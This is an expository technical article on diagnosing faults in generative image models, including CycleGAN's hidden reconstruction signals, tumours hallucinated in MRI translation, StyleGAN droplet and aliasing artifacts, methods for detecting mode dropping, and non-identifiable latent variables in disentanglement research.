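CycleGAN is a GAN that learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched examples. To translate between aerial photographs and street maps, it trains a generator $F$ from photographs to maps, a generator $G$ from maps to photographs, and one discriminator for each kind of image. If training used only the discriminators, $F$ could turn a photograph into any realistic map, including a map of somewhere else. Training therefore also penalises the difference between a photograph $x$ and its reconstruction $G(F(x))$, and does the same for maps. This is meant to make $F(x)$ a map of the place in the photograph.

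In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained such a model on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and noticed that the reconstructions were suspiciously good. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map had a plain grey area there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. Since many photographs fit the same map, $G$ couldn't have inferred the dots from the visible map.

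When Chu and colleagues raised the local contrast of the generated map, fine variation appeared in areas that had looked uniform. They then added random noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed on average:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(x)+z)-G(F(x))\|_1$$

Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 brought $V$ close to its maximum. Lossy JPEG compression of the map also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in a faint, fine-grained pattern rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

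An image has plenty of room for such a pattern. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. If each value can rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, these changes can encode about 39 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph of that size.

Chu and colleagues also found that they could make $G$ output a chosen photograph by making an invisible change to almost any map. The change needed became smaller as training went on, so $G$ was becoming more sensitive to faint signals. They describe this as "hiding" information, but it requires no intention. The two kinds of image contain different amounts of information, yet the penalty requires a full reconstruction, and a faint signal satisfies the penalty without making the map look unrealistic to the discriminator.

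This diagnosis required knowledge of the training objective and access to the intermediate map, which is internal to the pair of generators but is an ordinary output of $F$. Examining the channels of $F$ and $G$ might show how $F$ encodes the signal and $G$ decodes it. That would be helpful to know, but neither the diagnosis nor the remedies depended on it.

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) tests two changes to training. One adds noise to the translated image before the second generator receives it, which disrupts the faint signal. The other adds a discriminator that receives a real image and its reconstruction in random order and must identify the reconstruction. The paper tests both on translating pictures of one computer-rendered actor into pictures of another. The mean squared error of the translation fell from 32.5 to 22.2 with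 noise and to 23.6 with the extra discriminator. Sensitivity to noise fell from 6.5 to 1.1 with noise and to 2.4 with the discriminator. The translations therefore improved when the model could rely less on the faint signal.

They also devised an output test for models that translate video-game frames into coloured label maps, where each colour stands for a type of object. The test changes each pixel of the generated label map to the nearest colour in the official palette, which should erase most of the faint signal, and then reconstructs the frame. If the reconstruction gets much worse, the original reconstruction depended on information that the labels don't contain. By this test, the model with the extra discriminator relied more on the labels than the original model did, but it still passed on some information about road markings.

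### Tumours added and removed

The same design can do more serious damage in medicine. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) used a synthetic dataset of brain scans to train CycleGANs to turn one type of MRI scan, Flair, into another, T1, which shows tissue with different contrast. Half the Flair training images showed tumours, and the share among the T1 training images varied from 0% to 100% over 11 models.

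As that share rose, a classifier found tumours in more of the 300 translated test images. A model trained only on healthy T1 images removed tumours, and a model trained only on T1 images with tumours added them to healthy brains. The objective causes this because the discriminator compares translated images with the T1 collection. If no image in that collection has a tumour, the discriminator can easily recognise a translated image with a tumour as fake.

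The reconstruction penalty may not prevent this. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding by Chu and colleagues that a translated image can carry the information needed to reconstruct the original, so a model could delete a tumour in translation and still restore it. Someone who checked such a system by its reconstructions could see the tumour return and wrongly conclude that the translation had preserved it.

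Cohen and colleagues trained 22 more models with two other objectives, both of which use matched pairs of Flair and T1 images. One was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the source image together with its translation. The classifier's results were more stable for this model, but the pixel error against the true T1 image still varied with the share of tumours in the training data. The other objective, pixel error without a discriminator, gave the most consistent translations and failed mainly when the test images contained tumours but the training data did not.

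The classifier is a rough measure because it was only 80% accurate on the test set. It also doesn't measure size. In some examples it correctly classified every translated version of an image, even though the tumour visibly shrank or grew depending on the training data. The pixel error is useful here because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

Cohen and colleagues needed only paired outputs for this diagnosis and didn't inspect any internals. They varied the suspected cause directly, which probably gave them better evidence about it than looking at channels in one trained model could have. Their remedy is only the precaution that doctors shouldn't interpret translated images without proper tools to verify the translation.

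Those tools are hard to provide using output tests alone. A clinic doesn't need a generated T1 scan if it already has the patient's real one, so in ordinary use there is nothing to compare the translation with. The paired test can show that a model is unreliable in general, but not whether it has altered a particular patient's scan. An internal check might help, although Cohen and colleagues didn't try one. The problem is still relevant because *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), a work on GANs for medical images, describes CycleGAN as a way to translate images when paired data are lacking.

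### Droplets in generated faces

The internals mattered much more for StyleGAN. This face generator first turns its latent variables into an intermediate code $w$, which sets the scale of each channel at each layer. The original version also normalised each channel, separately for every image, by subtracting the mean of its activations and dividing by their standard deviation.

Most StyleGAN images contained blobs that looked like water droplets. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, looked for their origin in the network's activations. The droplet first appeared where the activation grids measured about 64 × 64, was present in all channels from there on, and became stronger in later layers. It was there even when it wasn't visible in the finished image. FID didn't help find the problem, since the score was 4.40 with the droplets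 and 4.39 after the redesign that removed them.

The droplets persisted even though the discriminator should have learned to detect such a regular fault. Karras and colleagues suspected that the cause was the normalisation, which discards the size of each channel's activations relative to the other channels. Later layers may need that information, and the generator can preserve it by creating a small, very strong spike. Suppose a 64 × 64 channel has activations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a patch of 25 positions takes the value 128, the standard deviation of the whole channel rises to about 10, and normalisation then makes the activations everywhere else about ten times smaller. By adjusting the spike, the generator can set the strength of the rest of the channel, but this leaves a blob in one place.

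Two findings support this explanation. When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation, the droplets disappeared. In rare images, perhaps one in a thousand, the original generator failed to form a droplet, and these images were severely corrupted. In the example they show, the facial features became too strong in the next layers, and several spurious droplets followed.

This second finding suggests that reasonable repairs can make the output worse. An engineer who saw a droplet in the activations might set it to zero, which would probably corrupt the good images, or keep only the samples without a droplet, which would select the corrupted ones.

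Simply leaving out the normalisation would have removed the droplets and slightly improved FID. But StyleGAN users can mix images by taking $w$ from one image for some layers and from another for the rest, and this needs something to counteract the scaling, which can amplify a channel tenfold or more. Karras and colleagues therefore replaced the normalisation with a calculation on the weights. If $s_i$ is the scale for input channel $i$, and $w_{ijk}$ is the weight from that channel to output channel $j$ at offset $k$, the new weights are

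$$w''_{ijk}=\frac{s_i\,w_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}(s_i\,w_{ijk})^2+\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The square root is the standard deviation that output channel $j$ would have if the incoming activations were independent with standard deviation 1. It depends on the weights and scales but not on the actual activations, so a spike can't affect it. The redesigned generator, which also includes other changes, is StyleGAN2.

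Explaining the droplets required looking inside the network. Trial and error might have found the crude fix of removing the normalisation, since someone retraining the model with one component missing at a time would eventually have tried it. It would have been less likely to find the replacement, which keeps the useful effect of normalisation and drops the harmful one.

The explanation has also been useful outside the original model. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports similar droplets in an image-translation model and attributes them to the same kind of normalisation layer, but removes them differently, by keeping that layer's parameters within fixed limits. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) traces the blobs to activations that grow selectively as they pass through the network, and proposes a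 simpler fix.

### Equal FID, different treatment of position

StyleGAN2 had another fault that a single image doesn't show. When a gradual change in the latent variables turns a head, the hair and skin texture should turn with it. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) found in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* that much of the fine detail stayed at the same pixel positions while the face moved. They showed this by averaging many images from nearby latent values. Detail that moves between images should blur in the average, but the fur in StyleGAN2's images stayed sharp.

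To measure the effect, they shifted the generator's input grid by a random amount and checked whether the output image shifted equally. Their score, EQ-T, expresses the remaining difference in decibels:

$$\text{EQ-T}=10\log_{10}\frac{I_{\max}^2}{\text{mean squared difference}}$$

Here $I_{\max}$ is the width of the pixel range, and a higher score is better. EQ-R is the same score for rotation. The redesigned generator, StyleGAN3, has a version T for shifts and a version R for shifts and rotations. These are the results for faces that nobody had aligned to a standard position, at 1024 × 1024 pixels:

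| Generator | FID | EQ-T | EQ-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, with an input that one can shift | 3.79 | 15.89 | 10.79 |
| StyleGAN3-T | 3.67 | 61.69 | 13.95 |
| StyleGAN3-R | 3.66 | 64.78 | 47.64 |

On a scale of 0 to 255 brightness levels, 15.89 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 41 levels, and 61.69 decibels to about a fifth of one level. FID barely reflects this difference. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, credits StyleGAN3 with improving both FID and the equivariance scores, but its FID was worse on aligned faces, at 2.79 for version T and 3.07 for version R, compared with 2.70 for StyleGAN2.

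The cause was not obvious, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere and its output should not depend on absolute position. Karras and colleagues traced the fault to several accidental sources of positional information, including image borders, the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at each pixel, and aliasing. Aliasing, the hardest to remove, is false detail that appears when a grid is too coarse for the signal it represents.

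When a network enlarges a 4 × 4 grid to 8 × 8 by copying each value into a block of four, later layers can use the block edges to tell odd columns from even ones. Each further doubling adds another such clue to a pixel's position, like another binary digit of its coordinate. Smoother enlargement methods leave fainter traces, but training can amplify them. The non-linear function adds to the problem by cutting off negative values, which creates sharp corners that the grid can't represent properly.

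StyleGAN3 uses much stronger filters when it enlarges a grid. It also raises the resolution before applying the non-linear function, then filters the result and returns to the original resolution. Karras and colleagues introduced the changes in stages, training on 256 × 256 images. Over two of these stages, EQ-T rose from 19.5 to 24.6 and then 30.6, while FID worsened from 5.21 to 6.02 and then 6.35. A developer who accepted only changes that improved FID would have rejected both. Later changes brought version T to an EQ-T of 63.0 and an FID of 4.62.

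The new generators also differ inside. In StyleGAN2, all the channels seem to encode the strength of a feature. In StyleGAN3, some encode phase, meaning the position within a repeating pattern, and seem to provide a coordinate system attached to the surface of the face. The evidence is visual and comes from example channels.

Output tests were enough to detect and measure this fault, but explaining and fixing it required analyzing how each operation in the network affects position. The pictures of the channels suggest how the new generator places detail, but the diagnosis didn't depend on them. Part of the fault remains, because the teeth still don't move correctly when the head turns. Karras and colleagues suspect the discriminator, which they hadn't redesigned.

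### Whether better tests or retraining would cost less

A sceptic could reasonably reply that most of this work needed better output tests, followed by retraining. Neither of the two image-translation faults required inspecting channels, and EQ-T is itself an output test, although you have to be able to shift the generator's input to run it. The fixes for CycleGAN, the droplets and the sticking texture all involved training new models, even though the causes were understood.

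Perceptual path length, which Karras and colleagues used in the StyleGAN2 work, is another better test, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret a channel. It measures how much the image changes, according to a network's features, when the latent variables change very slightly. Karras and colleagues compared two cat generators that both had an FID of 8.53, with precision of 0.64 and 0.62 and recall of 0.28 and 0.29. The second produced cat-shaped objects more often, and its path length was 387, compared with 924 for the first.

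Retraining with more capacity can also improve a score more than diagnosis does. Enlarging the original StyleGAN lowered its FID from 4.40 to 3.98, whereas removing the droplets lowered it by 0.01. But the larger model still had the old normalisation, so it presumably still had the droplets. Its lower FID would be of little use to someone who also cares about visible blemishes.

Looking inside can also show where extra capacity would help. StyleGAN2 builds its image by adding contributions from layers at different resolutions. Karras and colleagues measured these contributions and found that the 1024 × 1024 layers did little more than sharpen a 512 × 512 image. They doubled the number of channels in the higher-resolution layers, which gave the generator 22% more parameters, and FID fell from 3.31 to 2.84.

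Published energy figures give a rough idea of how much electricity retraining takes. The StyleGAN2 project used 132 megawatt-hours, of which the final face model took 0.68, or about half a percent. The StyleGAN3 project used 225 megawatt-hours. Training one more model therefore takes little energy compared with finding out what to change. These totals don't separate the runs that tested an explanation from ordinary tuning, so we can't tell from them whether structural analysis saves energy overall.

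The droplets in StyleGAN's images are the best evidence against relying on tests and retraining alone. A GAN's discriminator already tests the output automatically, and in the StyleGAN experiments on faces it processed 25 million images per training run. The droplets survived because the generator depended on them to compensate for the normalisation. Training against a droplet detector might have made the droplets less visible, or it might have led to more of the corrupted images that appear without them. Nobody seems to have tried this, but the generator's dependence on the droplets is a reason to expect problems.

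It seems sensible to start with the outputs and, where possible, to vary the training data or the inputs in a controlled way. The case for looking inside the network gets stronger when a fault keeps returning after retraining, or when the question is about how the model works. It is strongest for people who have downloaded a finished generator and have neither its training data nor the hardware to train another. If the model has a fault, they have to find it in the weights and activations, work around it or use a different model.

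## Finding what a model fails to generate

Mode dropping is a model's failure to generate some kinds of example present in its training data. A "mode" here is a cluster of similar examples, such as churches with people standing in front of them. This fault can't be seen in any single generated image, because it is the absence of a kind of image.

Looking at samples is a poor way to find what a model fails to generate. If 1% of the training photographs show a bicycle, even a perfect generator will produce no bicycle in about 37% of batches of 100 images. If a batch of several thousand had no bicycles, that would suggest a gap, but a person would notice only if they thought to look for bicycles. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, add that people can't remember enough of the training data to notice that the samples vary less than the data does.

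### Why a GAN can leave things out

The proof that an optimal generator matches the data, and so omits nothing, assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out what happens when the discriminator has only $p$ parameters. In the simplest version, they measure the distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ by the largest gap that any discriminator $D$ in the available class $\mathcal{F}$ can find:

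$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\big|$$

Let $\mu$ be the real distribution and $\nu$ a list of $m$ images drawn at random from it. For one fixed discriminator, the average output over the list is probably close to the average over $\mu$, because the chance of an error above $\epsilon$ falls exponentially with $m\epsilon^2$. The number of noticeably different discriminators grows only exponentially with $p$, so once $m$ exceeds roughly $p/\epsilon^2$, times a logarithmic factor, the two averages are very probably close for all discriminators in the class at once. None of them could then reliably distinguish a generator that only returns those $m$ images from the real distribution. Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from $p$.

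With 10 million parameters and $\epsilon=0.1$, $p/\epsilon^2$ is a billion images, far more than the three million bedrooms that DCGAN trained on. A random list of that length would contain people and fences in about the right proportions, so the theorem doesn't explain why a generator would omit a common object. The theorem shows only that fooling the discriminator doesn't guarantee variety. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that results of this kind leave open whether the generator covers all the modes.

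Suppose 2% of the photographs contain a fence, and a generator omits exactly those images but otherwise matches the data. Then no discriminator, however large, can find a gap above 0.02 between the real and generated images. Learning to produce fences would therefore improve the generator's score only slightly, and not at all until the discriminator has learned to recognise them.

The usual generator loss may make omissions more likely. Li and Malik cite a proof by Arjovsky and Bottou that, with an ideal discriminator, maximising $\log D(G(z))$ minimises the reverse KL divergence, $D_{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$, minus a bounded quantity. If the data form two equally common clusters and the generator reproduces only one, the reverse divergence is only $\log 2$ (about 0.69), whereas the forward divergence, which maximum-likelihood training minimises, is infinite. But Li and Malik also point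 out that the proof assumes access to the true distribution. With a finite set of training images in its place, the reverse divergence is infinite or undefined if the model produces anything new.

This contrast suggests that VAEs, which maximise a bound on the likelihood, should be less likely to miss parts of the data. Li and Malik even say that maximum likelihood guarantees full recall, but the guarantee seems weak in practice. If a cluster holds 1% of the data and the model generates it 100 times too rarely, the average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.04 nats per image. In *CADMA*'s tests on photographs of faces, the one VAE had a coverage of 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a latent diffusion model, 0.48 for StyleGAN-XL and only 0.19 for another GAN.

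A bigger discriminator isn't an obvious remedy either. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues that high-capacity discriminators generalise poorly from a finite training set, which also stops the generator from learning the distribution. It proposes a penalty on the discriminator's gradients. According to *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026), newer training methods have substantially reduced mode dropping. But variation within a mode can still collapse when very different latent values produce nearly the same image. De Mitri and colleagues still list lack of diversity among the typical problems of GANs trained on small datasets.

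Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to test for low variety from samples alone. If a generator can produce $N$ equally likely images, about $1.2\sqrt{N}$ draws give an even chance of a duplicate, so for a million images a batch of roughly 1,200 is enough. Frequent duplicates in small batches therefore indicate that the generator produces few distinct images, and Arora and Zhang report fairly low variety in well-known GANs. The test estimates how many distinct images a generator can produce, but it can't identify what is missing.

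### Counting objects

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) wanted to identify what a GAN leaves out of its images. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. They then compared the average number of pixels per image in each class. If curtains cover less area on average in generated bedrooms than in real ones, the generator under-produces curtains.

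They also condensed the comparison into one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD):

$$\mathrm{FSD}=\|\mu_g-\mu_t\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

This is FID with pixel counts in place of Inception features, where $t$ marks the training images and $g$ the generated ones. They also compared two random sets of real bedroom images to see how much of the distance is sampling noise.

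| Compared with real bedrooms | FSD | Examples of under-produced objects |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |
| Other real bedrooms | 5.57 | None expected |

StyleGAN's distance is about four times the noise level, so it still has measurable gaps.

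The class-by-class comparison is more useful than the FSD for finding omissions, because large objects dominate the FSD. Suppose beds shrink from 20% of the image to 16% while people fall from 0.5% to nothing. With areas measured in percentages, the beds add 16 to the first term and the people add 0.25, although only the people have disappeared. The average area also falls by the same amount whether a model generates half as many people or people half as large.

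The same approach works on other data if someone can list the kinds of example it contains. *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)* (2025) counts how many of the recurring patterns in household appliances' electricity use each of several generators reproduces. One GAN reproduced 3% of the patterns on average, and another reproduced 51%. Several generators that reproduced few patterns were still competitive on measures of power level, because a model that generates only one operating state can still get the level right.

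Such counts apply to one saved version of a model. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Air Shower Simulation* (2025) describes a GAN that simulates particle showers, which its developers saved every 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Different versions missed different parts of the data, so a gap in one version isn't necessarily a limit of the architecture.

### Reconstructing photographs with the missing object

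A low count may mean that the generator omits people, or that it draws them so badly that the segmentation network doesn't recognise them. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contain an under-produced object and searched for the generator's closest imitation of each. This search is called inversion. In its plain form, it looks for the latent variables $z$ that minimise the difference $\ell(G(z),x)$ between the generated image and the photograph $x$.

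For a five-layer generator, gradient descent can find a $z$ whose output matches the target image by repeatedly adjusting $z$ to reduce the difference between the two images. This method failed on the 15-layer Progressive GAN. The difference is a non-convex function of $z$, so the search gets stuck at points where every small adjustment makes the match worse, even though a better match exists elsewhere.

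Bau and colleagues demonstrated the failure on 100 images that the generator had produced. An exact $z$ exists for each, so any remaining error comes from the search. Gradient descent and a network trained to predict $z$ from the image both reconstructed the images poorly, and combining the two helped only slightly. If a person is missing from such a method's reconstruction of a real photograph, nobody can tell whether the generator or the search caused the omission.

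They solved this by inverting only the later layers. Splitting the generator at some layer gives $G(z)=G_f(r)$, where $r$ is that layer's activations and $G_f$ is the layers after it. $G_f$ can produce every image that $G$ can, because each of those images comes from some $r$. So if no $r$ makes $G_f$ produce an image, then no $z$ makes $G$ produce it.

The search for $r$ still needs a good starting point. For each layer $g_i$, Bau and colleagues trained a small network to recover the layer's input from its output. They chained these networks together and fine-tuned the chain into an encoder $E$, which gives a first estimate $z_0=E(x)$. Then they ran $z_0$ through the early layers, adding an adjustable correction $\delta_i$ after each one:

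$$r=\delta_n+g_n(\cdots(\delta_2+g_2(\delta_1+g_1(z_0))))$$

The search minimises $\ell(x,G_f(r))+\lambda\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2$ over the corrections $\delta_i$, with $\lambda=1$. The penalty keeps $r$ close to activations that the early layers could plausibly compute. This method reconstructed generated images with more than 99% accuracy.

When reconstructing real photographs, the generator left the missing objects out entirely rather than drawing them badly. In church scenes, it omitted large human figures and filled in the scene as if nobody had been there. It omitted the parallel lines of a fence in the same way. This helps explain how a generator can have serious gaps and still produce attractive images. Rarity alone doesn't explain which objects are omitted, since the church generator left out people even though they are more common in the photographs than fountains. Bau and colleagues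 left the reason open.

They also tested the generators on photographs of unrelated scenes. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. The church generator sometimes kept the overall shape of a building but lost its architectural style.

### How much a reconstruction proves

The step from $G_f$ to $G$ is sound, but a failed reconstruction proves an omission only if the search found the best available $r$. The 99% figure supports this for typical generated images, which the encoder also trained on, but less strongly for photographs of unusual content. Suppose the generator could draw a large human figure, but only from one latent draw in 1,000. A test on 100 random images would include such a figure only about 10% of the time, so it would provide little evidence about whether the search can find one.

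The penalty on the corrections can also cause a reconstruction to fail. If the encoder's first estimate is far off for an unusual photograph, a good $r$ may require large corrections, and the search may return a worse image that requires smaller ones. A failed reconstruction is therefore strong evidence of an omission, but not proof. The evidence would be stronger if the search still failed from several starting points and with weaker penalties.

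Whether some rare $z$ could produce a missing object matters mainly to someone who wants to choose $z$ deliberately, and hardly at all to someone who only draws random samples. If none of 10,000 generated images contains the object, we can be 95% confident that the model generates it in less than about 0.03% of images, provided the segmentation network recognises it.

A successful reconstruction proves even less, because $G_f$ can produce images that $G$ can't. For example, the early layers might turn a single latent number $z$ into two activations, both equal to $z$. The later layers might then draw a window if the first activation is positive and a person if the second is negative. The whole generator could draw a window or a person but never both. Layer inversion would still reconstruct a photograph with both, by setting the activations to 1 and −1. Cutting the network at a later layer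 makes the search easier but lets more omissions go unnoticed.

Bau and colleagues recognise this and suggest using whole-generator inversion as a complement. The whole generator can certainly produce any image built as $G(z)$, even if a better $z$ exists. If $G_f$ can reproduce an image but the whole-generator search can't, it remains unknown whether the whole generator could produce it. Some of the published evidence may be of the weaker kind, since the caption to the bedroom examples describes them as $G(E(x))$, the output of the whole generator without a search over $r$.

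The same reasoning applies to later inversion methods for StyleGAN, which often let the search pick a different code $w$ for each layer. Ordinary sampling uses one $w$ for all layers, so these methods search a larger set of images than sampling can produce. They may reconstruct photographs more accurately, but a good reconstruction is weaker evidence that the generator would ever produce the image in ordinary sampling.

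### Omissions that nobody listed

Segmentation counts can reveal an omission only if what's missing is one of the 336 classes. A missing architectural style doesn't change the count for "building", and Bau and colleagues noticed this kind of omission only by looking at reconstructions.

Coverage scores need no list of classes, and they can identify individual real images that have no generated neighbour. *CADMA* did this for 25,000 images from a StyleGAN-XL model of CIFAR-10. The uncovered photographs included old-fashioned aircraft and roosters, which a count of aircraft and birds would probably have missed. A person still has to look at the uncovered images and work out what they have in common. *CADMA*'s measure of under-represented regions, which it labels "mode dropping", also has to be interpreted carefully because it excludes real images with no generated neighbour. In a test that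 gradually emptied six of seven clusters, this score rose at first, then fell when the clusters had disappeared completely.

Other scores can miss a gap or even move the wrong way. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) divides data into ten clusters and deletes half of the cluster whose removal shifts the overall mean least. All the tests it tried, including one based on the Fréchet distance, rarely detected the loss. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) randomly discarded 80% of a set of generated brain scans and found that recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308. Recall uses spheres around the generated scans, and the remaining spheres had grown to reach more distant neighbours. Coverage, which uses spheres around the real scans, fell from 0.384 to 0.152. Because the scans were discarded at random, this experiment shows the effect of a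 smaller sample more than the effect of losing a particular kind of scan.

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the fixed list of classes with a learned one. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image's features as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Its dictionary had 32,000 items, which they treat as visual concepts. For 10,000 captioned photographs, they had four diffusion models generate an image from each caption and compared how strongly each concept appeared:

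$$\delta(k)=\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}[\xi_k(x')]-\mathbb{E}_{x}[\xi_k(x)]\big)$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $x'$ is a generated image, $x$ is a real one, and $\sigma$ maps the difference to the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both images, and a concept counts as suppressed if its value is below 0.1. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82, while the correlations of version 1.5 with PixArt and Kandinsky were only 0.41 and 0.46. Some gaps were therefore specific to a model, such as Kandinsky's failure to draw a pan that the other three drew. Rare concepts tended to have larger errors.

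These models received a caption for every image, so the omissions are failures to draw something on request, whereas Bau and colleagues measured what a GAN leaves out of random samples. The threshold could also miss some complete omissions because $\delta(k)<0.1$, taken literally, requires the average strength to fall by more than 2.2, which is impossible for a concept whose average in real photographs is below 2.2. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 images may be too few for the rarest concepts, and that their method can't detect concepts that the feature network and the dictionary represent poorly.

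## Working out what the latent variables control

The latent variables are the easiest part of a classic GAN or VAE to experiment on, because there are few of them and anyone who can run the generator can choose their values. The obvious experiment is to take one sample, change a single latent variable in small steps while holding the others fixed, and watch how the image changes. Researchers call this a latent traversal or sweep.

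Changing one latent variable at a time sometimes makes it clear what each one controls. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) varied each of the ten latent variables of a VAE variant trained on 3DShapes, a set of computer-drawn pictures of an object in a coloured room. Individual variables controlled the colour of the object, the wall or the floor, the object's size, or the orientation. In a standard VAE trained on the same pictures, a single variable often changed several of these at once.

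Sweeping a latent variable is an intervention, so it gives sound evidence about what that variable does in that network, near that sample. But the variable may not correspond to anything a person would name, and it may do something different if the network is retrained.

### A rotation that leaves the images unchanged

Suppose a bedroom generator $g(z_1,z_2)$ has two latent variables, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The first controls the position of the bed and the second controls the brightness. Now define two new variables by turning the plane through 45 degrees:

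$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The cloud of points $(z_1,z_2)$ is round, so turning it makes no difference, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent standard normal variables. A second generator can undo the turn before doing anything else:

$$g'(u_1,u_2)=g\Big(\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)$$

Both generators produce the same distribution of bedrooms. But in the second generator, raising $u_1$ by 1 raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by about 0.71, which moves the bed and changes the light. We can't tell the two generators apart using the GAN objective or any score computed from samples.

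The second generator can perform the rotation without an extra layer, because the first layer of a generator like DCGAN already multiplies the latent variables by a matrix, and using a different matrix there has the same effect.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) makes the same argument for VAEs. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the distribution of images $p(x)$, but it changes which latent values correspond to which image. A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters produces a given distribution of data, so a VAE with the usual Gaussian prior is not identifiable. Training can get the distribution of images right, but Khemakhem and colleagues call the other distributions a VAE learns "generally, quite meaningless".

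A rotation only works if the latent distribution is round. DCGAN draws its latent variables from a uniform distribution, whose cloud is a cube, and a rotated cube is a different shape. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem that covers this case too. Take any two or more latent variables that are independent and have a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, yet almost everywhere

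$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

A function can transform the latent variables so that every new variable depends on every old one. For uniform variables, one can build such a function by converting each variable to a standard normal, rotating, and converting back.

According to the theorem, no method can find the "true" factors from images alone for every possible dataset. Suppose a method recovers variables that match $z$ perfectly. If the true factors were instead $f(z)$, the images would be the same, so the method would recover the same variables, but they would be completely entangled with the true factors.

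Locatello and colleagues don't rule out success in practice. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method then needs inductive biases (tendencies to favor some solutions over others) that suit the data.

### β-VAE and the 12,000 models

β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known attempt to build in a helpful preference. It multiplies the KL penalty in the VAE objective by a constant $\beta$:

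$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With $\beta=1$ this is the ordinary VAE. A larger value, often 4, penalizes latent variables more heavily for carrying information about the image. The model therefore uses its variables sparingly, and researchers hope that each one it uses will control a separate aspect of the image, a property called disentanglement.

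Several later methods penalise dependence between the latent variables directly. FactorVAE and β-TC-VAE penalise the total correlation, which is zero only when the variables are independent. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariances between different latent variables towards zero.

To measure disentanglement, researchers use artificial datasets in which they know the factors behind each picture, such as shape, size and position. For one score, DCI disentanglement, they train a predictor of each factor from the latent variables and check whether each variable is important for only one factor. Another, the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), measures how much more informative one latent variable is about a factor than the next most informative one. If two latent variables encode object colour equally well and nothing else, both score well on DCI disentanglement because each encodes only one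 factor, but the MIG for colour is zero.

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths per method, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. Every model had the same network architecture and ten latent variables. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

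Successful runs are hard to identify because the scores require labels for the true factors, and anyone with those labels could use them in training. Locatello and colleagues tried to select models using quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the size of the KL penalty, but found no dependable pattern.

They also tried choosing the settings on one labelled dataset and using them elsewhere. With the same dataset and score but a new random seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the score was also different.

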